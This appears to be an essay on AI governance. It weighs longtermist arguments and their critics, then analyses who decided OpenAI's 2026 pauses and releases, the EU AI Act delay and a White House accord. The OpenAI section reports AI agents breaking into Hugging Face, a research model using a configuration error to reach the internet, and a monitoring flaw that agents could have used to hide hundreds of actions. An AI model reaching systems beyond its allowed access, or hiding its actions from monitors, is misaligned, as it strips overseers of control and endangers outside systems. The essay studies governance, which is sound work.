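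President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). None of those measures limits how fast a company may train its next model. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September because of problems with its own agents, not under an agreement with its rivals.

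So far this is close to what Dafoe's theory predicts. The leaders of competing companies can sincerely want to slow down and still release new models, because each expects the others to continue. But a few weeks is too short a time to test the theory. If expectations can decide whether firms race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, public statements might help once companies believed them. Evaluators inside each company could give companies better reason to believe them.

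The international step depends on governments. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue with it, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November.

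## The longtermist case and its critics

The longtermists whom Dafoe mainly addressed in 2020 argue for working on AI governance from five premises: future people matter morally; there may be an enormous number of them; AI could end their prospects or lock in a bad future for them; what people decide now can change the odds of either outcome; and few people work on the problem, so one more researcher or grant can make a large difference.

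In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue from premises like these for a very demanding view, *strong longtermism*, which holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, the claim holds even if the far future begins only a hundred years from now. A more modest longtermist treats the long-term future as one key priority among several.

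### Whether future people matter

Most people accept that a harm matters just as much if it happens later. They would still blame a company for burying drums of poison that would take 150 years to leak. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley generalise this in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, claiming that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

The case for preventing extinction also depends on the claim that the absence of future people would be a loss, even though nobody would be left to suffer it. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so the lives that would have followed are no loss. The war that kills everyone is then worse mainly because it also kills the remaining 1%.

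Many people seem to have no settled opinion on whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged that it is. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

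Greaves and MacAskill reply that longtermism doesn't depend on preventing extinction, because people could also guide the development of superintelligence so that whoever lives later lives well. This reply works against mild person-affecting views but less well against strict ones. Any large decision about AI will change who meets whom and which children they have, so within a few generations the world will contain different people than it otherwise would have. A bad decision that led to a mediocre future would therefore not make the people living in it worse off, because they would otherwise not have existed. The reply is strongest for futures full of misery, since most people who hold person-affecting views still think it wrong to create lives of terrible suffering.

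### How many people there might be

If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting that billion years, with ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, ten billion times higher, because people might settle space or create digital minds.

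The choice between those figures matters greatly. Greaves and MacAskill use the estimate of 10²⁴ to compare two ways of preventing extinction with the best charities for people alive today. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with 100 trillion.

| What $100 buys | Expected lives saved, if 10²⁴ future people | Expected lives saved, if 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
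| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 0.02 |
| The best charities for people alive now | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lower figure, the charities are the better choice. A reader who put humanity's chance of lasting a billion years at 10% instead of 0.1% would again favour spending on pandemics, but not on asteroids. The argument therefore depends on either considerable optimism about human survival or a belief that most future people will live in space or inside computers.

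### Whether AI could end or fix their prospects

The effects of most human actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last once they come about. Extinction is the clearest example. Another would be a world in which a superintelligent system, or the people who controlled it, enforced one set of values indefinitely.

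In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 1 in 10. He multiplied two estimates, a 50% chance that AI would match humans by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it did. Dafoe repeats the 1 in 10 figure in a footnote with Ord's other estimates, which include 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together.

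This was one philosopher's judgement in 2020, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Someone who kept Ord's 20% but now thought human-level AI almost certain by 2120 would put the risk at nearly 1 in 5, though events since 2020 might also raise or lower the 20%. Other estimates from those years were similar. Joseph Carlsmith put the risk by 2070 above 10%, and the median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave 5%. Shulman and Thornley caution that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with slight rewording of the questions.

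Because so many lives are at stake, longtermists would think the risk worth reducing even if it were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10, provided somebody knew how to reduce it.

### Whether anyone can change the odds

Critics doubt that anyone knows how to improve the far future. Every action has distant effects that nobody can foresee. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road may alter which children strangers conceive that night, and one of those children might become a tyrant or cure a disease. If there is no reason to expect one more than the other, the driver can ignore both.

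*Cluelessness* is harder to dismiss when there are specific reasons to think an action could do good and specific reasons to think it could do harm. A grant for safety research might make AI systems safer, or it might help a company sell them and so speed up a race. A warning that superintelligence would bring enormous power might persuade a government to restrain its development, or to build it first.

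Greaves and MacAskill examine five versions of this objection and conclude that none defeats their argument. They add that a donor who is unsure what will help can fund more research or save the money for later. This answer works well for asteroids, since finding one is unlikely to make anything worse. It is less reassuring for AI, because people disagree about whether a given measure would help or harm, and a donor who waits to find out may act too late.

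Another objection is that longtermists rely on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill discuss spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligence for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people now. Critics call this *fanaticism*, because the same reasoning would favour any chance, however small, if the benefit were large enough.

Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections and offer two replies. One is that rejecting fanaticism has strange consequences too. Suppose a person would trade a certain benefit for a 99% chance of one ten times larger, then trade that for a 98% chance of one ten times larger again. If she keeps accepting such trades, she ends up with a minuscule chance of an immense prize. To avoid this, she must refuse a trade at some step, which means letting a slight drop in probability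 outweigh a tenfold increase in the benefit.

They also reply that the probabilities may not be so small. An American's chance of dying on the roads is about 1 in 8,000 a year, so the chance on any one journey is far below 1 in 100,000, yet most people wear seat belts. This argument works well for a government deciding whether to spend $1 billion, but less well for someone deciding whether to donate $1,000, whose share of the chance would be about 1 in 100 billion.

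The premise that few people work on the problem was stronger in 2020, when Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Since then, several legislatures have passed laws on frontier models, and governments have set up institutes to test them. Some questions may still have nobody working on them, but a newcomer can no longer assume this is true of the whole field.

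### Thorstad's result

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts longtermists' ethics and decision theory for the sake of argument, then shows that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk *less* valuable.

His starting model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Multiplying each probability by *v* and adding the results gives the expected value of the future, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. With ten billion lives a century, that is 40 billion lives, far fewer than 10²⁴.

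Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*, and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later centuries, a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*.

For example, halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v*. Halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point, and survival is worth 50*v*. Both gains equal half of *v*, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but makes survival worth less. Removing one percentage point of risk instead gains 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%, so the pessimist has *less* reason to act.

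These gains are still large. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, or a billion lives if each century contains ten billion. Thorstad disputes the claim that the value is astronomical and so dwarfs that of work on poverty or disease.

He tries several ways to rescue that claim. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only 4.5*v*. An action that cut the risk by 10% in every century would be worth five-ninths of *v*. So even an institution that permanently governed AI slightly more safely would not have astronomical value in this model, as long as risk remained near 20%.

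The most promising defence of the longtermist case is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming that risk is 20% in each perilous century, including this one, and then falls permanently.

| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
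|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20*v* | 8*v* | 3*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 1 in a million | 20,000*v* | 8,200*v* | 2,700*v* | 290*v* |

If risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*. For astronomical value, risk has to fall a long way, and preferably soon.

Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. AI gives longtermists a possible reason to believe it, since a superintelligence that served people well might protect them from every other danger. This fits the idea that AI could lock in a future, because a system able to enforce bad values forever could presumably also enforce peace. But a longtermist who relies on this argument has to defend a prediction about what such a system would do, which is much more specific than the claim that AI is dangerous.

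Uncertainty about future risk favours the longtermist. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the 10% cut at about 200*v*. So Thorstad's result undermines the case for astronomical value only for people who are very confident that risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. The reply also suggests that annual risk could be far lower than economists have assumed. Lower risk would make the future longer, but accepting it means giving up the alarming estimates that draw many people to the subject.

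In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) also argues that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) suggests that long-term effects decide what is best in fewer situations than many longtermists suppose.

### The case without longtermism

About 8 billion people are alive now. Cutting the risk of extinction in their lifetimes by 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 of them in expectation, without counting future people. Greaves and MacAskill imagined spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is a reduction of the same size. If the catastrophe were extinction, they would be spending $12,500 per present life saved. The best charities save a life for about $4,000, so a donor who cares only about people alive today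 should probably still choose them. A rich country's government should spend the $1 billion, because it routinely pays millions of dollars to prevent one death.

Shulman and Thornley make the government's case in detail. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they estimate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe within a century. On that estimate, Americans alive today have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

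They then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They judge that the package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $7 million or more, so the benefit is at least $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

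The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment instead of data. But on their figures, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself with a much smaller reduction of about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Sceptics would still reject the spending if they thought AI had almost no chance of killing billions of people this decade, or that the money would achieve nothing.

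Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think governments shouldn't base policy on its best-known argument, because it would justify too much sacrifice. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents never left. Voters would reject this, so no democracy could sustain it. A longtermist can answer that valuing future people equally doesn't entitle a state to demand unlimited sacrifices for them, just as valuing foreigners equally doesn't. That is right, but a finance ministry still needs a rule for how much safety $1 billion must buy, which cost-benefit analysis provides.

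Shulman and Thornley also claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further measures partly duplicate them. For instance, if two precautions would each halve the danger from engineered pathogens, the second to be adopted would remove only a quarter of the original danger. Longtermism would then matter mainly for *pure longtermist goods* such as refuges, which would save few people now but could help survivors rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think it acceptable for longtermists to persuade the public to pay for these. If Americans gave an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

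The two approaches could differ more over how fast to develop AI. Much of the harm from a long delay would fall on people alive today, including those for whom cures came too late, while most of the people who gained from extra safety might not yet exist. A calculation that counts deaths would also give little weight to a permanent tyranny that killed few people. In both cases, a longtermist has reasons for caution that cost-benefit analysis largely leaves out.

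Still, the arithmetic supports Dafoe's view that the field deserves investment whether or not one accepts longtermism, though longtermists and others might spend the money on different problems.

### Objections from democracy and ideology

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group had based its study of such risk on moral views that few people share, including the view that humanity ought to achieve a technologically advanced future. They feared that such views could justify dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance to stop anyone building a weapon of mass destruction. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from that vision of the future, and to give the public more say.

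Cremer and Kemp's objection applies even to the definition of existential risk, which includes the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Somebody has to say what that potential is. If a future public voted never to build superintelligence or settle space, some longtermists would have to call the result a disaster and others a legitimate choice. Shulman and Thornley answer part of the objection by asking longtermists to respect what citizens are willing to pay for. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to have a larger role, which could include helping to decide which risks to study.

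Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once defended longtermism, make a more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven movements, among them transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that these movements now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, people who warn about superintelligence and people who rush to build it often share a utopian goal.

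The history of an idea doesn't show that it is false, and a person can fear AI without belonging to any of the seven movements. But Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on that history. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose, but nobody can write a complete test for a system meant to do everything. They recommend building narrower systems, which many longtermists would also consider safer.

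### The charge of distraction

Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than their present products. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial and notes that concern about existential risk had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

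*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

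Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a consistent *New York Times* style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

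Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised people's rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. In every group of the last experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

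One contrary result came from the experiment that included Britons, in which existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many hypotheses, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger American experiment found no such effect, and its estimate of +0.11 could easily be chance. It was not an exact replication, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of just one.

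These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget present harms. They are weaker evidence about the people whom critics accuse of being distracted. A minister has limited time in parliament, and a foundation has a fixed budget, so either could neglect discrimination to focus on extinction risk even if public opinion stayed the same. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

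Campaigners may have the opposite difficulty. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, report that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection between the scenarios and their own lives. Concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. This matches the ratings Hoes and Gilardi collected and suggests that anyone seeking public support for governing extreme risks has a practical reason to take nearer ones seriously.

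### Common ground and the longtermist label

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the two camps were treating several separate questions as one. Researchers may differ over whether they study present or future AI systems, immediate or lasting effects, well-established or speculative problems, and moderate or extreme harm. Police use of face recognition, for example, involves present technology but could change the balance of power between states and citizens for generations.

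Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that the camps cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Someone worried about racial bias and someone worried about bioweapons could both back a law that gave outside auditors access to AI models. The agreement would be harder to keep if the auditors had money to test for only one of these dangers. It might also fail over whether companies should let anyone download their models, since free access weakens a few firms' control of AI but also helps people who want to misuse it.

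The term *longtermist AI governance* makes such alliances harder, because it usually defines work by people's motives. The review by the Institute for Law & AI quotes one definition that covers any research, advocacy or talent training motivated by longtermism. Another covers work that has intellectual and social ties to longtermism and prioritizes humanity's long-term trajectory. *Long-term* AI governance covers any activity that could affect the long-term future, whatever the reason for it. An engineer who fears for her children and therefore tests whether models can help terrorists make a virus is doing long-term AI governance but not longtermist AI governance.

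Several organisations have moved away from the longtermist label. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist grants "Global Catastrophic Risks". The Institute for Law & AI was once the Legal Priorities Project, which had an openly longtermist research agenda. Its review now uses the term "advanced AI governance". The label had also become a liability after the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had funded many longtermist projects. An organisation can now advise a government on dangerous AI without mentioning future generations, though 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* still makes the case under that name.

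## How decisions about AI are made

Longtermists and their critics both want to change decisions about AI, so both need to know who makes those decisions and what influences them. Matthijs Maas defines terms for analysing this in an appendix to his review for the Institute for Law & AI. A *key actor* is a person or organisation whose decisions significantly affect how advanced AI turns out. The effect can be direct, as when a developer releases a model, or indirect, as when a government changes what developers may sell. A *key decision* directly affects the outcome and is hard to reverse. Key actors carry out their decisions with *levers*, tools they control such as a safety test, a budget or a law.

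Everyone else needs a *pathway to influence*, a way to persuade, pay or compel a key actor. An *asset* is anything that helps them do this, such as a research finding, a network of contacts or a memorable story. Suppose an engineer discovers that an unreleased model can hack into banks. Her discovery is an asset, and a meeting with the chief executive is a pathway. The chief executive is the key actor, and control over who can use the model is the lever.

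Films, as well as scholarly work, can influence policymakers' decisions about AI. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) lists examples, including a *Mission: Impossible* film that deepened President Biden's concerns about AI before he signed an executive order on it.

Maas defines key actors and key decisions in terms of each other, so an analyst needs a separate test to identify one or the other. The definition also requires a key decision to be hard to reverse, which excludes some important choices. A pause in training would rarely qualify, for example, because the company can end it whenever it likes. Publishing a model for anyone to download clearly qualifies, since nobody can recall the copies.

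### Who decides what

Maas lists Carl Zeiss among the potential key actors. Zeiss is a German company that supplies lenses to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Zeiss makes no decisions about chatbots, but if it stopped supplying ASML, AI developers would eventually run short of new chips. The table shows who usually makes each main kind of decision and leaves out such distant influences.

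| Decision | Who usually makes it | Who can limit the choice |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | A developer's executives and research leaders | Investors, cloud providers and chipmakers |
| What to release | The developer's chief executive or a deputy | The board, and regulators in some countries |
| What to buy | Companies, public bodies and consumers | Boards, and legislatures that set purchasing rules |
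| What to permit | Regulators of particular products, such as medical devices | Courts, and the legislatures that give regulators their powers |
| What to forbid | Legislatures, and governments that control exports | Courts and voters |
| What to disclose | Developers, above a legal minimum | Legislatures, auditors and whistleblowers |

Neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a general-purpose model. Executives at a few companies therefore decide whether to train and release these models, and most other people can only respond. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a chatbot but can't stop a company from making it. Those executives also largely control what others know when they respond, because developers disclose little beyond what they choose to.

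### OpenAI's pauses and releases in 2026

OpenAI had to decide several times in 2026 whether to keep training and releasing models after its agents reached computer systems outside the company. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, it suspended research in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted it piece by piece. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

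OpenAI was also preparing Astra, a model that it said had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. It would test the model further and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited group of organisations.

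Later in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, news outlets reported that the company would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* attributes the decision to a failure to meet the company's safety requirements.

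OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla has begun to fix them. This suggests why a company might release a dangerous model to only some people.

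OpenAI did not say in its August statement who had made the decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the chief executive, or someone he designates, make every final decision about release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or his designate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

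OpenAI also wrote the rule it had to follow. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any model that reached the critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI set stricter requirements and let the Astra work that met them continue. The framework's wording arguably allows this, but it left OpenAI to set the conditions for resuming its own work.

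Nearly all the information came from inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not previously monitored every training run in which its models used tools. In October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have exploited one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither had verified this. Executives and directors who relied on the same monitoring could have missed the same activity.

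Competition gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* notes that Anthropic released new models days before Astra. Ruberry (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. OpenAI's precautions also took resources and time. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, and said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

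Researchers and officials were meanwhile calling for stronger oversight, which gave OpenAI a reason to be careful. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra just before the conference was embarrassing, so the decision is some evidence that the company's safety tests can stop a release. But OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 range a week earlier and had more on the way, so it still had new models to sell. It also released Astra only 27 days after first warning that the model might be critically dangerous, and a company that expected to lose its main product for a year might decide differently.

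Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's board could have reversed any of these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could have reviewed them and demanded reports. No US agency had the power to review Astra before its release, although California could sue afterwards if OpenAI had broken its published safety framework. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the EU.

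OpenAI has since added more internal checks. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. OpenAI writes that the advisory group and the board's committee "may" examine these judgements, which doesn't oblige anyone to consult them. Some decisions now fall to the staff on duty. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security breach is false.

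### The EU's postponement

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

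The Commission argued mainly that technical standards were not ready. Companies need these standards to know, for example, how to show that hiring software is accurate enough. European standards bodies, which Maas listed among the potential key actors in 2023, were responsible for writing them. Few voters have heard of these bodies, but their delay gave elected politicians a reason to change a law.

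Companies had also pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Civil-society groups opposed weakening the Act. The Commission's first plan supports its technical explanation for the delay. Under that plan, the duties would have started soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early.

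Either the Parliament or the Council could have blocked the change, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that breaches the treaties. But if either had blocked it, the duties would have begun in August without the standards, so the approaching deadline gave both a reason to accept the delay. Legislators also used the law to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, starting in December 2026, which gave members who disliked the delay a reason to vote for the whole package.

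This decision left a much better public record than OpenAI's decisions did. Anyone could read the proposal and the amendments, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. But a job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will have waited 16 months longer for the Act's protection, and will have had far less influence over the timetable than the companies that sell the software.

### The White House accord

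The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 needed only the agreement of President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Congress did not vote on it. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

Both sides had reasons to prefer a promise to a law. Trump had said that he did not want to put brakes on AI, but the Hugging Face attack had made it harder for him to do nothing. The companies faced demands for oversight, and a promise let them show that they were responding without accepting penalties or a limit on how fast they trained models. They may still have signed in good faith, since a company that wanted strict rules might also accept a weak agreement as a start.

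The accord's outside auditors are meant to provide better information for later decisions. Whether they do will depend on what they may inspect, who chooses them and who reads their findings. An auditor who reports only to a company's board may help the board, but gives Congress and the public little information.

Any company could have refused to sign the accord, and those that signed can still ignore it. Congress could replace it with a statute. In Maas's terms, the president used his public standing as a lever on the companies, and the accord will become a key decision only if it has a lasting effect on what they do.

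### What research contributes to a decision

Most governance researchers will never decide whether to release a model or postpone a law. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe uses a two-stage *asset-decision model* to describe how their work could still matter. Research first produces assets, and then somebody uses them to make an important decision, perhaps years later. That person might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat, an activist or an AI researcher.

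Dafoe contrasts two views of which assets matter. On the *product model*, funders pay mainly for written answers to specific questions. This suits research with a well-defined goal, such as a COVID-19 vaccine. On the *field-building model*, most of the value comes from how doing the research helps people become more competent, meet others with different expertise, gain authority and move into jobs where they can advise decision-makers. Dafoe guesses that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research lies outside its written results. For technical safety research, he attributes more of the value to the results, but still less than half.

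Dafoe still thinks the quality of the papers matters, because a governance researcher may gain skill and credibility mainly by trying to write something good. Similarly, governments award grants for basic research largely on the merits of the proposed work, even when they justify the spending by the skilled workers and new businesses it creates. Dafoe also thinks that written answers become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent, for example when somebody must draft a new institution's constitution.

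Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells's early description of atomic bombs had helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the most serious plan for preventing one, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, almost defeated the plan. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, then distorted the plan and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts must be able to adapt what they know to the negotiation in front of them and have trusted access to those with power "in the room".

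### Testing the model

Dafoe gives no data for the 80%, and it is hard to see what data would establish it. Suppose a treaty needs both a written plan and an expert whom ministers trust. If either were missing, there would be no treaty, so each could be given all the credit. The facts would not determine whether the plan deserves 80% of the credit or 20%. The two also depend on each other, since ministers may trust the expert only because she wrote a good plan.

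Dafoe's own example includes influential writing, since Szilard learned from a novel and the experts of 1946 put their plan in a report. When he made the estimate, Dafoe was directing a centre that trained governance researchers, so he had a reason to think well of training. A funder could test part of the claim by comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly won a fellowship and applicants who narrowly missed one. That would show whether fellowships help people get influential jobs, but not whether better decisions followed.

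The decisions of 2026 suggest that written products now matter more than the estimate implies. OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of a threshold it had written down 16 months earlier. It acknowledged that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which dangers to track, and that some of its procedures resembled Anthropic's, so companies were learning from each other's documents. In the EU, the lack of finished standards helped delay a law. Dafoe anticipated something like this when he wrote that products gain value as problems become clearer. People still mattered, because somebody had to run and interpret the tests on Astra.

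Influence through trusted advisers also raises a question of accountability, because the public rarely learns what an adviser told a minister in private and so can't check it as they could a published report. Groves had the access that Dafoe wants experts to have, but he was wrong about an important question. In a footnote, Dafoe blames him for spreading the false belief among American leaders that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Groves could spread this belief because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's supplies of nuclear material.

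Dafoe would probably answer that the remedy is more expert advisers from more fields, so that no single one controls what leaders hear. Leaders will take private advice from somebody, and lobbyists will still offer it if independent researchers don't. This is a good reason to involve researchers, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. Dafoe wants research funding to give prestige to people with "thoughtful perspectives on long-term risks from AI", and funders may find people thoughtful mainly when those people share their views.

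OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits for sensitive material. It would help if the company published that summary with each release, because outsiders could then see when the chief executive had overruled the group.

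## What it means to decide well

An outsider who learned that OpenAI's chief executive had overruled his safety advisers would still need a standard for judging that decision. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe says good decisions are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. He does not define these words, so people who accept all five can still disagree about almost any case. The table defines each word strictly enough that a decision can fail to meet it, using the example of a city council that buys software to flag welfare claims that might be fraudulent.

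| Standard | A decision meets it if | How the council could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | It achieves its stated aim | Investigators find no more fraud than before |
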